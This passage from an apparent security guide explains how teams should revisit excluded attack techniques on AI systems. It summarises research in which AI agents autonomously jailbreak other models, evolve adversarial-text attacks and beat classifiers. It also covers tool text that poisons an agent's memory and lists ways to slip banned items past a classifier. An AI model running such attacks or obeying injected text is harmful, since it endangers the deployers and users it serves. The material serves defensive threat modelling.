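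The catalogue changes too. ATLAS grew by about seven techniques and sub-techniques a month between September 2025 and May 2026, which is few enough for someone to check each month. Retired entries can also return. In its October 2026 release of ATT&CK, MITRE restored a technique for getting a malicious app onto a phone that had last appeared nine major versions earlier. The release's detailed notes have no list of new mobile techniques, so a team that checked only the lists of new entries would have missed it. MITRE also publishes the changes to ATT&CK in a machine-readable form, so a short script could flag any that affect a team's records.

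### When AI does the skilled work

"It takes rare skill" is the weakest reason to exclude a technique, because AI systems can increasingly supply the skill.

In an early test, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents the descriptions and code of 75 defences that protect image classifiers against evasion. The agents had to write programs that generated images that beat the defences. Fifty-one of the defences came from real research projects, and 24 were simplified versions from a self-study course. One agent beat 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones, and the best result on the real ones was 21%. The gap suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Models have become much better at coding since then, so the 21% is probably a poor guide to what current agents can do.

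Jailbreaking a chatbot takes even less expertise. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver gave four AI models written instructions to persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests. The attackers then planned and held ten-turn conversations without human help. For 68 of the 70 requests (97%), at least one of the 36 pairings produced an answer with the maximum harm score. When the researchers made the same requests directly, no model gave such an answer to more than about 4% of them.

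The 97% overstates the risk to a company that uses one model. Across all four attackers, the most resistant target gave a fully harmful answer to only 3% of the requests, while the least resistant did so for 90%. AI models also scored the answers, and agreed with one another only moderately on some measures. Still, none of the attackers needed a human expert. A company that excludes jailbreaks should do so because its model resisted a serious test or because a jailbreak would do no harm.

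AI agents can also improve on experts' published methods. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 existing methods for calculating text that makes a language model misbehave. The agents could see how well each method had worked, write new ones, and test them with a fixed amount of computation. They repeated this writing and testing about 100 times per run without supervision.

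| Target | Best earlier method | Best method from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content | 48% | 80% |
| A large model hardened against prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

The agents had developed the methods they used against the second target on smaller, unrelated models. However, the test was easy, because the attack only had to make the model output one fixed word.

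The agents mostly combined known ideas and tuned the settings, and they did much worse without the library of earlier methods. But attackers could build a similar library, because this one came from published research. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so blocking attackers from one company's model wouldn't necessarily stop them.

These methods worked on new models, but the attacker still needed full access to the target to calculate each attack. *Claudini* therefore matters most to companies that run open-weight models, which attackers can download. *AutoRISE* (2026) applies a similar loop to programs that write jailbreaks. A coding agent edits the program, runs it against several models, and keeps or discards the change according to a score that depends on three AI judges.

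The wider trend suggests that agents will keep getting better at this work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. In METR's original results, this length doubled every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). An update in November used much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

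Models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. But an agent can often check automatically whether an attack on a model has worked, so attacks resemble the tasks on which models are improving fastest. Choosing a victim and deciding what is worth stealing take more judgement, but a criminal can make those decisions.

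Techniques ruled out because attackers lack access or motive are more likely to stay ruled out than those that only require skill, which an AI agent might supply. In network intrusion detection, an agent might write the code that turns a calculated change into working traffic, but it still couldn't see whether the system had raised an alert. A capable agent also doesn't give a thief write access to the bank's training data, or give a patient a reason to want the wrong diagnosis.

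A team can find the fragile verdicts by rating every attacker one skill level higher and checking which verdicts change. In the online booking business, the fully restricted agent had a risk score of 3 for leaks to a malicious customer with low skill. If an AI system raises that customer's skill to moderate, the score doubles to 6. A verdict that changes this way needs a review date as well as an event that reopens it. A review every three months seems reasonable, given how fast models are improving.

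Defenders can use the same agents. *Claudini* argues that nobody should trust a defence that fails against this kind of automated attack. A company could ask a supplier whether its defences have passed such a test, or run one itself.

### When an ordinary break-in supplies the access

Attackers can also chain techniques, using one to gain the access that another requires. For example, a criminal might trick a bank engineer into revealing a password, then download the fraud classifier and sell it to card thieves, who could calculate which payments would get through.

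The first step is an ordinary intrusion, which is common. MITRE's October 2026 release of ATT&CK lists 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns. Attackers used AI in at least one campaign, the breach in Mexico, so AI may also make this first step easier.

A chain can also occur within a single agent. Baek and colleagues describe text from an outside tool that distorts an agent's reasoning, stays in its memory, and later causes an action that nobody authorised. Their classification shows which parts of a system a threat affects and which boundaries it crosses, but not in what order, so a team that needs the order can draw an attack tree.

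Raff and colleagues would reply that an intruder who has got this far usually has simpler ways to do harm. This is often true. Someone who controls the shop's customer database will probably sell the data, and has little reason to plant false documents for the assistant.

But the reply holds only if the intruder has broad access, and many break-ins give only limited access. Suppose someone steals the password of a freelancer who edits the shop's help pages. The pages are public, so there is nothing in them to steal, but the thief can add a false refund hotline, which the assistant will pass on to customers. An attack on the model can also outlast the break-in. Even if the bank resets the engineer's password, the card thieves will still have the classifier.

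It therefore helps to ask what the AI technique would add to what the intruder can already do. If it adds nothing, the team can leave it excluded; otherwise, it belongs on a separate list of things to check after a break-in. The bank could also prepare by logging every download of the classifier and keeping a tested replacement ready.

A break-in should prompt the team to reconsider discarded techniques. The team can search its records for every technique it excluded because attackers lacked the access the intruder has now gained. If the intruder could read and change the bank's model file, the team would need to reconsider whether an attacker could copy the full model, use it to calculate evasion attacks, or tamper with the running model.

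### Attacks that the catalogue doesn't list

Filtering a catalogue can only remove entries, so a team that relies on it will miss any attack that nobody has listed. This is a particular concern for systems with several agents because they are fairly new.

In the comparison of frameworks by Nguyen and colleagues, ATLAS gave at least moderate guidance on 52.8% of the threats to such systems, and direct, specific guidance on 9.8%. The frameworks were weakest on threats from agents' unpredictability, and next weakest on data leaks. Five threats got no more than minimal guidance from any framework, but three concern specialised planning methods and one is a catch-all for "other" risks.

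These figures don't show that ATLAS misses half of all attacks on groups of agents. The language model that suggested the threats was told to find ones unlike the known risks of single systems, so older frameworks were bound to score poorly. The paper also cites the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came out before MITRE added many of its entries on agents. And a framework can list an attack with little guidance on how to stop it.

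The comparison is still a good reason to use more than one list. ATLAS scored highest on attacks that exploit trust between agents, while OWASP's agent security project scored highest on agents' tools, identities and memory.

To find attacks that are missing from every list, a team can start from the harm. It writes down the outcomes it most wants to avoid and asks how somebody could cause each one by any means. For the marketplace, one such outcome is a banned weapon on sale. A seller could:

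- alter the photo to fool the classifier
- change the copy of the classifier on their phone
- send the photo straight to the marketplace's server, skipping the app and its check
- upload a photo of a harmless object and describe the weapon in the text
- get a harmless photo approved, then replace it

The first two are on the marketplace's list of realistic techniques. The last three don't involve the classifier, so a catalogue of attacks on AI may not include them, but they are probably easier. The marketplace can apply the same four tests to each.

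The same exercise can uncover weaknesses in a defence. Suppose the shop lists "we pay a false refund" as an outcome and relies on staff to approve each refund. If staff see only the assistant's summary, they may approve something they didn't intend to. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar threat, in which the label "Update customer record" hides a direct change to a company's database. The shop could reduce the risk by showing staff the amount, the account and the original order, taken from its own records.

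This method depends on people thinking of the right outcomes, so staff who deal with complaints and fraud are worth including along with engineers. If they find an attack on the AI system that no catalogue lists, they can propose it to MITRE, which has made it easier to submit new techniques to ATLAS.
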